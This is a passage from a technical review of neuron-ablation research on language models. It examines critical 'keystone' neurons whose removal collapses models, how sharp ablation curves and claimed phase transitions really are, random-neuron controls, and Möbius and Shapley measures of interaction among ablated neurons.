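The ranges cover the ten categories. LLaVA's neurons were the same for every category, and its collapse carried over to prompts without any image.

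Lu and colleagues conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust than LLaVA, but they ranked the two models' neurons with different scores. They set α to 0 for LLaVA, which removes the gradient from the score, and to 1 for InstructBLIP, which keeps it. The results therefore don't show whether InstructBLIP is more robust or whether the search was worse at finding the neurons that would disable it. Lu and colleagues chose the settings empirically, and argue that InstructBLIP's more complex attention makes the gradient necessary.

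The gradient may be misleading here because it describes a change to one neuron while all the others stay on. In an OR system, that change has almost no effect because the other units compensate, so every member of the group gets a low gradient. Multiplying by the gradient could then push the neurons that matter most as a group far down the list. InstructBLIP may have its own critical set of four or five neurons, hidden among thousands. Ranking the neurons in both models with and without the gradient would show whether it does.

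Qin and colleagues found something similar when they tried other scores on three models of about 70 billion parameters. Masking neurons ranked by gradient did only limited damage, even with 1,000 masked. Ranking by activation size, which was enough to find four neurons in LLaVA, also raised perplexity only modestly in these models, so leaving out the gradient does not guarantee a successful search.

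LLaVA also failed less suddenly than its perplexity suggests, because its descriptions got worse before its perplexity rose. On photographs of cars, masking the first four gate neurons lowered the CLIP score from 31 to 21 and left stray fragments such as "archivi" in the descriptions, while perplexity stayed stable. Masking the fifth neuron then raised perplexity more than a thousandfold.

Lu and colleagues say that their sets may not be minimal. In their main experiments, they mask neurons cumulatively and never test each one alone, so the results show only that the neurons are necessary as a group.

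### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues searched for neurons that are active in every kind of task. They gave each model four prompts: a general knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a coding task and a word problem in Chinese. For each prompt, they averaged the size of each neuron's activation over the whole answer and selected the most active fraction of neurons within each weight matrix of each layer. They kept only the neurons selected for all four prompts. They then zeroed increasing fractions of these neurons and tested the model on benchmarks for the same four skills.

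The sets that caused collapse range from 22 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. In all 19 models, zeroing the set reduced accuracy to exactly zero on all four benchmarks. Repeating the search with different prompts recovered mostly the same neurons. Ji and colleagues compared the sets from five groups of prompts in pairs. On average, between 74% and 97% of the neurons that appeared in at least one of the two sets appeared in both.

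A model can score zero on every benchmark without collapsing entirely. Qwen3-8B did so but kept most of its ability to predict ordinary text, as its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose only from 15.7 to 23.7. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right on MMLU, one of the benchmarks, because each question has four possible answers. The score of zero therefore suggests that Qwen3-8B no longer produced answers the test could mark.

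Other models suffered much more, but usually less than under the ablations by Qin and colleagues. Six models appear in both papers. The table gives perplexity after ablation, on WikiText-103 for the noise ranking and on WikiText-2 for the keystone neurons:

| Model | Noise ranking: neurons | Perplexity after | Keystone: neurons | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 1.58 million | 42 | 807 |
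| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 1.76 million | 69 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 96,400 | 1,077 | 561 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3 | 281,000 | 126 | 31,526 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 1,280 | 563 | 391 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 | 5,590 | 2,090 | 7,781 |

In five of the six models, the larger set did less damage, so the two searches probably found different neurons. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the difference could be small. Any one of the four critical neurons can keep the model working, so ablating a set of 42 that missed just one of them would not disable it.

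The neurons' locations also differ. Qin and colleagues found theirs mostly in the first and last layers. Ji and colleagues found keystone neurons spread fairly evenly over all layers in the Llama models, and only the Qwen2.5 models had slightly more at the two ends.

Ji and colleagues also tested their sets only as wholes in their main experiments. They did not ablate neurons individually, and they enlarged the sets by many neurons at a time. Their results show that the neurons in a set are jointly necessary, but ablating a much smaller subset of a thousand-neuron set could cause all the damage, and ablating a single neuron could cause most of it.

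### What each team counts as a neuron

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "neuron." Lu and colleagues make their usage clear by giving the dimensions of the matrices they masked. The gate projection has 11,008 coordinates per layer, one for each hidden unit, so masking five of them removes five hidden units. In the down projection, they masked some of the 4,096 output coordinates, each of which combines output from all the hidden units. The five gate neurons are therefore better evidence than the four down-projection neurons that a small, local part of a model can disable the whole.

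Ji and colleagues define a neuron as a row or column of any weight matrix in the attention or feed-forward blocks. They count 1,245,184 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, or 38,912 in each of its 32 layers. The per-layer number matches the outputs of the four attention matrices plus the outputs of the up projection and the inputs of the down projection (the hidden units), with the gate projection left out. If they counted this way, they counted each hidden unit twice and left out the output coordinates of the down projection. Most of Qin and colleagues' critical neurons seem to be such output coordinates, so the keystone search could not have found them.

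Some percentages in the keystone paper are also unreliable. Ji and colleagues report that the 42 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct are 0.0034% of the total, which is correct only if the total is the 8B model's. Counted the same way, the 1B model has about 344,000 neurons, so 42 neurons are 0.012% of its total.

The neuron totals in Qin and colleagues' paper are much further off. The fraction they report for Llama-3-8B-Instruct implies 226 million neurons, about 180 times what Ji and colleagues count in a model with the same dimensions. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers with 29,568 hidden units each, or about 2.4 million in total. Even counting every output coordinate of every weight matrix in those layers gives 6.9 million, compared with the reported 1.1 billion.

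The paper's totals are about 165 times the number of output coordinates in this model, and the factor is almost the same in Llama-3.2-1B. The totals may count each coordinate once per token position, which would fit the similar factors, although the ranking passage had only 30 tokens. If the total is 6.9 million, three neurons are about one in 2.3 million, which is still tiny but roughly 170 times the share the paper gives.

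### Random neurons and other parts of the network

All three teams checked that the damage depends on which neurons they choose. Lu and colleagues masked the same number of random neurons in both of their models and saw a negligible effect. When Ji and colleagues did the same, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.3% to 70.6%, whereas turning off its keystone neurons reduced it to zero. Accuracy also changed little when they drew the random neurons from a single type of matrix, such as the down projection.

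Some random ablations also did damage. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing 126 random neurons lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, from 94% to 64%. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ablating the keystone neurons raised perplexity on C4 from 69 to 521, and ablating the same number of random neurons raised it almost as much, to 501.

Random neurons are also a weak control, because all the successful searches favour neurons with large activations and a random draw consists mostly of neurons with small ones. A stricter control would zero neurons that the search passed over but whose activations are just as large. Qin and colleagues came close to this when they tried ranking neurons by activation size. Their result suggests that, in models of around 70 billion parameters, activation size alone does not identify the critical set.

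Qin and colleagues also argue that the vulnerability is specific to the down projection. In three models of up to 3 billion parameters, they masked the most important neurons of the up and gate projections and describe the damage as mild. With 1,000 neurons masked, however, perplexity rose from 17.9 to 307 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and from 13.5 to 498 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The second increase is 37-fold, nearly three times the increase they count as a collapse in Qwen2.5-32B. Still, masking four down-projection neurons in the same models did far more damage, raising perplexity by four to five orders of magnitude.

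The random control for the gate projection has a further problem that makes it unusable. Its figures match those for masking the most important gate neurons digit for digit, probably because of a copying error. Masking attention neurons seems less damaging. Masking the 1,000 most important ones raised perplexity only to 24.4 in the 1B Llama model and to 14.8 in the 3B model, though in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct it rose from 18.2 to 109.

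Ablating five gate neurons was enough to collapse LLaVA, which is harder to reconcile with a weakness confined to the down projection. Three of these neurons are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30, out of 32 layers numbered from zero. The four critical neurons in LLaVA's down projection are in the same two layers, two in each. Hidden units in those layers write to the residual stream through the down projection, so the two sets may interrupt the same signal at different points. Lu and colleagues did not test this.

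The researchers found that damage to LLaVA's vision components had a different effect. They had to mask between 17% and 30% of the image encoder, or between 61% and 97% of the component that connects it to the language model, before the descriptions stopped matching the photographs. Even then, perplexity rose no more than about fivefold, and the model could still use language.

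## When an ablation curve is truly sharp

Outside the two small Llama models, most of the evidence for sudden collapse comes from cumulative ablation curves. To draw one, an experimenter ablates neurons one at a time in ranked order, measures the model's performance after each, and plots performance against the number of neurons ablated. Qin and colleagues drew a curve for each of their 21 models and call the sudden drops phase transitions.

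Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation curves to compare image classifiers. They ablated units in ten different random orders and averaged the results. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned from true labels. Across 192 networks with various training settings, the area under the curve had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new images.

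This method measures how heavily a network relies on a typical unit, but it is poorly suited to finding cliffs because a sudden collapse halfway along and a steady decline can have the same area under the curve. Averaging over ablation orders also hides cliffs. If ten orders each produce a collapse at a different point, the average curve falls in ten small steps. Finding a cliff requires looking at individual runs.

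### Three claims about a cliff

People who call a curve sharp may be claiming any of three things:

- **A large drop:** one step does far more damage than the steps before it.
- **A threshold in number:** the model fails once a certain number of neurons from some group are off, whichever ones they are.
- **A phase transition in the physical sense:** the change becomes sharper as the system grows, and would be a true jump only in an infinitely large system.

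Perplexity is a misleading measure of how sharply performance drops, because it is the exponential of the loss. If every ablated neuron added 1 to the loss, perplexity would go from 10 to 27, 74 and 201 in the first three steps and reach about 220,000 at the tenth. On a linear axis, this steady increase in loss would look like a sudden jump, with most of the rise in perplexity in the last two steps.

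The drop in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is truly sharp. Ablating its four critical neurons in numerical order adds 0.03, 0.06, 0.24 and then 11.06 to the excess loss, so the fourth ablation adds about 46 times as much as the third.

This model and its 3B relative also have a threshold in the number of neurons ablated. The subset tables cover all 24 orders in which the four neurons can be ablated. Whichever neuron comes last, ablating it adds at least 11 to the excess loss in the 1B model and at least 9.4 in the 3B model. But the threshold applies only to these four neurons. Masking ten random neurons in the 1B model's up projection left its perplexity at 17.92. In the other 19 models, the single order tested can show a large drop but not whether other orders would lead to the same result.

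When physicists test for a phase transition, they look for a change that happens over a narrower range in larger systems. Suppose a system works as long as at least half its units are on, and we switch each unit off independently with probability p. With 100 units, the chance of failure rises from about 2% to about 97% as p goes from 0.40 to 0.60. With 10,000 units, nearly the same rise happens between 0.49 and 0.51.

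The seven Qwen2.5 models come closest to a series in which only size varies. The table gives the rise in perplexity on WikiText-103 after Qin and colleagues masked each model's critical set:

| Qwen2.5 Instruct model | Neurons masked | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3 | 97,000-fold |
| 1.5B | 11 | 32-fold |
| 3B | 5 | 300-fold |
| 7B | 10 | 9,900-fold |
| 14B | 4 | 310-fold |
| 32B | 45 | 14-fold |
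| 72B | 3 | 2,200-fold |

Neither column shows a trend with size. Even a trend would not show whether the curve is truly sharp, because the height of a drop is different from its width. With a set of three neurons, one step covers a third of the range, so the curve is too coarse to show any narrowing. The data therefore support large drops in many models and a threshold in two, but "phase transition" is only a metaphor here.

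### One cliff, many explanations

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct collapses when the seventh neuron in its ranking is ablated. One explanation is that any one of the seven can keep the model working, as in the OR system. Another is that the first six are irrelevant and ablating the seventh alone causes the collapse. Both produce the same curve, which stays flat for six steps and then drops sharply.

Many possibilities lie between these two. If ablating more neurons never repairs the model, the curve shows only that some minimal set includes the seventh neuron. The other members could be any combination of the first six, including none, which leaves 64 candidates. For the 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the same reasoning leaves about 18 trillion.

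Qin and colleagues write that their curves illustrate how little damage comes from masking critical neurons individually, but only the first step of each curve shows the effect of masking one neuron alone.

The search keeps returning the same neurons, which shows that the ranking is stable but not that the model depends on every neuron near the top. A neuron with a very large activation would rank high on every passage, and so appear in the set every time, even if it were irrelevant.

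The position of the cliff also depends on the ranking. For the same model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the number of neurons in the set fluctuated when Qin and colleagues used weaker noise or too few noisy runs, and settled at seven only with a noise scale of at least 5 and more than 80 runs. A different ranking could move the cliff left by putting the members of a small minimal set first, or right by putting irrelevant neurons ahead of them.

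### Where the search stops

The size of a critical set depends on how much damage counts as failure. Qin and colleagues varied this threshold for three models. The table gives the number of neurons their search returned for each required rise in perplexity:

| Required rise | Gemma-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3-fold | 3 | 3 | 45 |
| 10-fold | 3 | 3 | 45 |
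| 100-fold | 3 | 3 | over 1,000 |
| 1,000-fold | 3 | 3 | over 1,000 |
| 10¹⁰-fold | 3 | 215 | over 1,000 |
| 10²⁰-fold | 3 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |

If two thresholds give the same number of neurons, ablating the last neuron raised perplexity past both at once. In two models, this increase was large on any scale. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, ablating the third neuron raised perplexity from less than 6.3 times its original value to at least 1,000 times. In Gemma-7B, it raised perplexity from less than 6.3 times to at least 10²⁰ times.

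For Qwen2.5-32B, the same reasoning guarantees only a much smaller jump. Ablating the 45th neuron raised perplexity from below 6.3 times its original value to above 10 times, which could be a step of only 1.6-fold. Ablating more than 950 further neurons did not raise it to 100 times. The curve could be a modest step followed by a long plateau, and the search would still report a critical set.

Qin and colleagues chose the tenfold threshold partly because the search found no critical set for some models at higher ones. This is practical, but it weakens the claim that critical sets are universal, since they picked a threshold at which every model has one. On WikiText-103, the sets for four of the 21 models raise perplexity less than a hundredfold. These sets have 11, 23, 28 and 45 neurons, and the last three are the largest in the study. In these models, the search may have accumulated ordinary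 damage until it passed a fairly low threshold, without finding a small group of neurons that the model depends on.

The search's stopping point also depends on a single passage of 30 tokens. A tenfold rise in perplexity on that passage means a total loss increase of about 69, which could come from just five tokens each becoming a million times less likely. Tests on the larger text collections confirm the damage in all 21 models, but the exact stopping point is less certain, especially where the curve has no abrupt change.

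### When the score produces the jump

A similar dispute concerns emergent abilities, which small language models lack and which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) explains their argument that scoring each answer as right or wrong can produce a jump even though the probability of a right answer changes smoothly.

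Suppose a test answer is 50 tokens long and every token must be correct. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.99, it gets the whole answer right 61% of the time. If that probability falls to 0.90, it succeeds 0.5% of the time, even though perplexity on those tokens rises by only 10%.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the claim that the jumps are unpredictable, since a continuous score can make the same change predictable. They do not object to all-or-nothing scores in general, and such a score may still be the right one for a user who needs a complete answer.

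*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) replies by testing models at intermediate stages of training on two multiple-choice exams. It measures accuracy and two continuous scores: the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer. All three begin to improve only once the training loss falls below a certain level, so the tipping point does not depend on using accuracy.

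The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that continuous scores smooth out some jumps, while others persist as a split between training runs that differ only in random seed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of such jumps as contested.

When Ji and colleagues turned off the keystone neurons of Qwen3-8B, its benchmark scores fell to zero, but its perplexity on C4 rose only from 15.74 to 19.53. Turning off random neurons raised it to 17.15. The loss therefore increased by 0.22 for the keystone neurons and by 0.09 for the random ones.

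DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has the opposite mismatch. Random ablation raised its perplexity on C4 almost as much as keystone ablation did, so perplexity alone would barely distinguish the two. But the randomly damaged model still scored 45.8% on MMLU, close to its original 47.7%, while the model without keystone neurons scored zero.

The two measures can disagree because perplexity is calculated by giving the model the true preceding text at every step, while in a benchmark the model continues from its own output, so one mistake can lead to more. The model must also put its answer in a form that the scoring program recognises, and Qwen3-8B may have stopped doing so after ablation. Comparing the probabilities it gives to the four answer letters would help test this, but Ji and colleagues report only accuracies for these benchmarks.

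Qin and colleagues use even stricter scoring. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, they accept an answer only if it matches a fixed sentence exactly. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options, they accept a few more formats but first fail any response that seems incoherent. Random guesses in the right format would score about 10% on MMLU-Pro and 25% on GPQA Diamond, so here too a score of zero suggests unusable answers. Even an intact model can lose many points under these rules. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 18.7% on GPQA Diamond, below chance, before any ablation. It is a reasoning model, and the test cut its responses off at 50 tokens, probably before it had finished reasoning.

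Still, strict scoring can't explain the zeros that Qin and colleagues found in their three largest models, because some of their other tests are scored very leniently. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, they give credit for any response that shares a word with the correct answer. On MGSM, a set of maths problems, they give credit for any response that shows two of six signs of mathematical reasoning, such as an arithmetic symbol and the word "therefore", even if the answer is wrong. The damaged models scored zero on these tests too, and their perplexities were in the tens of thousands or millions. Unlike Qwen3-8B, which collapsed only by some measures, these models collapsed by all of them.

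### Comparing with random neurons

A sudden collapse when ranked neurons are ablated matters only if ablating other neurons doesn't cause one too. Qin and colleagues tested this by masking random neurons in the up projection of three small models, with 100 random draws for each set size. When they masked 10 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, perplexity barely changed, and its standard deviation across draws was 0.008. When they masked 1,000, perplexity averaged 112.8, with a standard deviation of 191.4.

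A standard deviation that large is evidence of a heavy tail. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, and numbers between 1 and 430 with an average of 112.8 can't have a standard deviation as high as 191.4. So at least one draw must have raised perplexity above 430, which is 24 times its original value. By the tenfold rule, that random draw disabled the model, although Qin and colleagues write that they observed no collapse. It also did more damage than masking the 1,000 top-ranked neurons of the up and gate projections, which raised perplexity to 307.

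These figures could come from about 80 draws near the original perplexity and 20 near 500. The actual spread may differ, but an average would not show such a split. A better report would give the median, the worst draw and the share of draws that crossed the failure threshold.

This doesn't undermine the result for the four critical neurons, since four is far closer to 10 than to 1,000. But Qin and colleagues don't report separate figures for random neurons in the down projection, where most of their critical neurons are. The most useful comparison would be to mask four random output coordinates in the same layers.

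Ji and colleagues extended random ablation until it disabled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct entirely:

| Random neurons ablated | MMLU | MATH500 | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.3% | 49.6% | 11.8 |
| 1,408 | 70.5% | 47.8% | 12.0 |
| 8,576 | 57.9% | 22.0% | 14.9 |
| 14,272 | 49.7% | 13.0% | 19.0 |
| 43,136 | 21.4% | 0% | 142 |
| 100,800 | 4.4% | 0% | 1,647 |
| 144,064 | 0% | 0% | 7,910 |

This decline is gradual on every measure. Bringing all four benchmarks to zero required ablating about 144,000 random neurons, compared with 90 keystone neurons. MMLU accuracy also fell below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because more and more answers became unusable.

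Random ablation is a poor way to find a group of neurons that are jointly necessary. Ablating a random tenth of all neurons has a 1 in 10 chance of including a particular neuron, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including all four members of a particular group. The model will almost always fail from accumulated damage before the whole group is ablated. A smooth curve under random ablation is therefore good evidence that few neurons are fatal individually, but almost no evidence against small critical groups.

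Ji and colleagues also ran a stricter control by ablating the neurons with the largest weights. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this lowered MMLU accuracy from 75.7% to 45.2% and MATH500 accuracy from 74.8% to 10.8%. Ablating the same number of random neurons lowered them only to 74.5% and 68.8%. Ablating the keystone neurons still did more harm than either control, but comparing them only with random neurons makes them look more exceptional than they are.

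### Rankings that miss important neurons

A flat curve can mean that a model is robust, or that the ranking put the wrong neurons first, as the gradient ranking did in the three largest models that Qin and colleagues tested. Researchers have long disagreed about what makes a neuron important. Morcos and colleagues tested class selectivity, which is high when a unit responds mainly to one kind of image. In their networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, selectivity had a correlation of −0.43 with importance, so more selective units tended to matter less. They concluded that highly selective units may not be necessary for good performance.

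In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy was the wrong test. When they ablated a unit that responds to beds in a network that recognises 365 kinds of places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Selectivity predicted these drops in accuracy on individual classes well. Whether a ranking finds the important neurons therefore depends on which drop in accuracy the experimenter measures.

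They also drew cumulative curves by ablating, at each step, the remaining unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Ablating the five most damaging units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and ablating ten lowered it by more than 40, while ablating random units had a negligible effect. Unlike a fixed ranking, this search accounts for the units already ablated. It can still fail on an OR system, where no unit appears to matter until only one is left.

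In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) examined rankings of neurons for grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, an early language model from Google that represents each word as 768 numbers per layer, and treated each number as a neuron. Finding the best subset of neurons of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A ranking that adds one neuron at a time becomes more likely to miss the best group as the group grows.

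Antverg and Belinkov found that a model does not always use the information in its neurons. A separate classifier could predict an attribute very well from small sets of neurons chosen by one ranking, but altering those neurons changed the model's own predictions less than altering neurons chosen by a simpler ranking.

Ablation curves were also a poor guide. In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 had no effect on the output. In some cases, ablating neurons from the bottom of a ranking worked better than starting from the top. Zeroing can also miss neurons that the model uses. For Spanish gender, zeroing 50 top-ranked neurons in layer 2 caused errors on 1% of words, but shifting the same neurons towards their typical values for the other gender caused errors on 49%.

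Later work has adopted part of this advice. Qin and colleagues and Ji and colleagues test their rankings by changing the model's activations, so they directly measure whether the model uses the neurons. But Qin and colleagues still assume that the most critical neurons are among those most sensitive to noise, and that adding neurons in order produces a set close to the best one. Antverg and Belinkov give good reasons to test both assumptions.

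### A protocol for establishing a threshold

The following steps would show whether a cliff reflects a threshold in a group of neurons:

1. **Fix the rules in advance.** Choose the replacement value, the test text and several levels of failure before ranking anything. Plot excess loss, and continue the curve well past the first level.
2. **Reduce the set.** Begin with the whole set ablated and switch its neurons back on one at a time. If the model stays broken, leave that neuron on. If the model recovers, ablate the neuron again. When every neuron has had its turn, those still off form a minimal set, provided that ablating more neurons never repairs the model.
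3. **Test the subsets.** A minimal set with one member is a single fatal neuron. With two or more members, there is a collective threshold, and ablating every subset will show how sharp it is.
4. **Match the controls.** Draw hundreds of random sets of the same size, from the same layers and matrices and with similar activation sizes. Report how many of them disable the model.
5. **Use more than one score.** Report the probability of the correct answer alongside strict accuracy, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

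The second step takes only one test per neuron. In the weighted toy system, a ranking of C, D, A returned all three units. The second step would switch D back on permanently, leaving A and C as the minimal set. The third step needs at most 127 ablations per model for the 13 models whose sets have seven neurons or fewer.

Moving a threshold on purpose would be even more convincing. Morcos and colleagues came close to this with dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction of units at each step. They reasoned that a network could withstand dropout by copying information to several units, but that training would encourage only enough copies to survive the chosen fraction. They trained small networks to memorise random labels with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%. Each network kept nearly all its accuracy until about its dropout fraction of units was off, and then lost it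 quickly. Networks trained on true labels were much more robust past that point. One could train small language models with different dropout fractions and see whether their minimal sets grow with the fraction.

To establish a phase transition, researchers would need a series of models that differ in size but share the same data and design. They would also need to ablate in steps smaller than whole neurons, such as by partly reducing activations. They would then measure the range of ablation over which a model goes from working to broken, and check whether that range narrows as the models grow.

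## Measuring how far a group's effect exceeds the sum of its parts

A steep ablation curve shows that the damage came suddenly, but not how much of it requires the whole group to be off. To measure that, let v(S) be the damage from ablating a set of neurons S, on any scale, with v = 0 when S is empty. On the excess-loss scale, v(S) is the D(S) of the additive account. Given v for every subset of a group, we can split the group's total damage into a part that each neuron causes alone, a part that appears only when two are off together, and so on up to the full group.

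### From pairs to larger groups

For two neurons i and j, the interaction is the difference between the actual damage and the additive prediction:

m(ij) = v(ij) − v(i) − v(j)

If the joint damage is larger than the sum of the separate effects, it is superadditive. If it is smaller, it is subadditive.

With three neurons, part of the excess may come from pairs, so the formula has to remove that part too:

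m(ijk) = v(ijk) − v(ij) − v(ik) − v(jk) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k)

The signs alternate because subtracting the three pairs removes each single effect twice, and it should go only once. The same pattern of inclusion and exclusion works for a group of any size:

m(S) = sum over every subset T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

Here |S| is the number of neurons in S. For a single neuron, m(i) is v(i). This calculation is a Möbius inversion, and game theorists call the resulting terms dividends, a concept that John Harsanyi introduced in 1959 and developed in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). The terms for all subsets of S add up to exactly v(S).

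In the toy systems, where failure counts as a damage of 1, the terms are:

| System | Each single | Each pair | Each triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-of-four | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| AND | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The OR system has one non-zero term, at order four. The two-of-four system is also superadditive, since its single effects are all zero, but its highest-order term is negative because it corrects for the four triples, each of which already breaks the system. The sign of one high-order term therefore does not show whether the total damage is superadditive. Determining that requires comparing v(S) with the sum of the single effects.

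### The four neurons of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct

Qin and colleagues published the perplexity for every subset of their four critical neurons, but no interaction terms. The following values are a calculation from their figures. The first step is to turn each perplexity into excess loss. Ablating neuron 0 raises perplexity from 17.9204 to 18.4835, which gives v(0) = ln(18.4835 / 17.9204) = 0.031. Ablating neuron 1 gives 0.021, and ablating both gives 0.088, so their interaction is 0.088 − 0.031 − 0.021 = 0.036. Repeating this for all 15 subsets gives:

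| Order | Number of terms | Range, in excess loss | Sum, in excess loss | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 4 | 0.011 to 0.031 | 0.091 | 0.8% |
| Pairs | 6 | 0.024 to 0.036 | 0.178 | 1.6% |
| Triples | 4 | 0.097 to 0.146 | 0.490 | 4.3% |
| All four | 1 | 10.632 | 10.632 | 93.3% |
| Total | 15 | | 11.391 | 100% |

About 93% of the damage appears only when all four neurons are off. For the pure OR system, this share would be 100%. The remaining 7% is the mild, accelerating damage from smaller subsets, and every one of those terms is positive.

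In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the same calculation gives a total of 10.26 and a four-way term of 8.93, or 87% of the total. Much of the difference comes from one triple, neurons 1, 2 and 3, which has a three-way term of 0.71, while the other triples have terms between 0.04 and 0.24. This fits the earlier observation that neuron 0 alone does a poor job of keeping the 3B model working.

### Sharing the damage among the neurons

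An analyst may still want one number per neuron. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), is a standard way to get one. It was meant for players who earn something by cooperating. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For ablation, the players are neurons and the worth is damage. A neuron's Shapley value is the average damage that ablating it adds, over every order in which one could ablate the group:

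φ(i) = sum over every S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the size of the group. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. If the members of each subset split that subset's interaction term equally, each neuron's total is its Shapley value. With two players, this "divides the surplus equally," as Hart puts it, so each gets its own effect plus half the interaction.

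*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies the method to neural networks by removing units in many combinations. It justifies the choice with four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The shares must add up to the group's total, and a unit that never adds anything must get zero. Interchangeable units must get equal shares. If the damage is the sum of two scores, each unit's share must be the sum of its shares for the two scores.

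For neuron 0 in the 1B model, the calculation is short. Ablating it adds 0.031 when it goes first, an average of 0.064 when one other neuron is already off, 0.227 when two are off, and 11.154 when all three are off. Each position in the order is equally likely, so the Shapley value is the mean of the four numbers, 2.87. Over 97% of it comes from the case where the neuron goes last. The table gives the results for both models, in excess loss:

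| Neuron | 1B: ablated alone | 1B: Shapley value | 3B: ablated alone | 3B: Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 2.87 | 0.015 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 2.85 | 0.015 | 2.66 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 2.85 | 0.005 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 2.82 | −0.002 | 2.58 |

In the 1B model, the Shapley values are roughly 90 to 260 times the single effects. In the 3B model, the two measures rank the neurons differently. Ablating neuron 3 alone slightly improves the model, yet its Shapley value is higher than that of neuron 0, which has the largest single effect of the four.

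These Shapley values divide the group's total effect among its neurons. In the 1B model, no single ablation adds close to 2.85 to the excess loss. Each adds either less than 0.25 or more than 11, depending on which neurons are already ablated. Shapley values also don't show how the units interact. Every unit in the AND, OR and two-of-four systems has a Shapley value of 1/4, although the AND system fails at the first ablation and the OR system only at the last. Anyone who reports Shapley values should therefore report the interaction terms too.

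### How the scale changes the answer

Whether damage is additive depends on the metric. Suppose ablating either of two neurons alone doubles a perplexity of 10, and ablating both raises it to 40. In excess loss, each neuron adds 0.69 and the pair adds 1.39, so the interaction is zero. In raw perplexity, each adds 10 and the pair adds 30, so independent damage looks superadditive, with an interaction of 10.

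Accuracy can make the combined damage from ablating two groups look subadditive, because it can't fall below zero. If ablating either of two unrelated groups lowers a score from 70% to 0%, the additive prediction for ablating both is a loss of 140 percentage points, but the score can only fall by 70.

For the four neurons in the 1B model, the raw-perplexity version looks like this:

| Order | Sum, in excess loss | Sum, in raw perplexity |
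|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.091 | 1.64 |
| Pairs | 0.178 | 3.44 |
| Triples | 0.490 | 11.34 |
| All four | 10.632 | 1,585,536 |
| Share of the four-way term | 93.3% | 99.999% |

The additive prediction is nearly the same whether one adds losses (19.62) or perplexities (19.56). But in raw perplexity, the four-way term is so much larger than the others that it hides the smaller interactions, which show that the damage was already accelerating. Each neuron's Shapley value is about 396,000, and the largest and smallest differ by only about one.

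Excess loss is also the better default because it is an average over tokens. By the last of the four conditions, a neuron's Shapley value for a text is therefore the average of its values for the individual tokens, and the same holds for every interaction term. Perplexity lacks this property, and a few tokens that become extremely unlikely can determine the result for the whole text.

The main result still holds on any scale where a perplexity of 25 is close to 18 and far from 1.59 million. On such a scale, ablating all four neurons does much more damage than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone.

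### Parallel copies and units in series

Joint damage is superadditive when neurons act as parallel copies, like the units of the OR system, and subadditive when they act in series, each depending on the one before. In the AND system, for example, the first ablation already does all the damage.

The word "redundancy" is confusing here because it has two meanings. One is that several components can each do the job, so we should expect superadditive damage when they are ablated together. Some researchers, including Kendiukhov (2026) in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, instead use it for overlap between the effects of ablations, which makes the damage subadditive.

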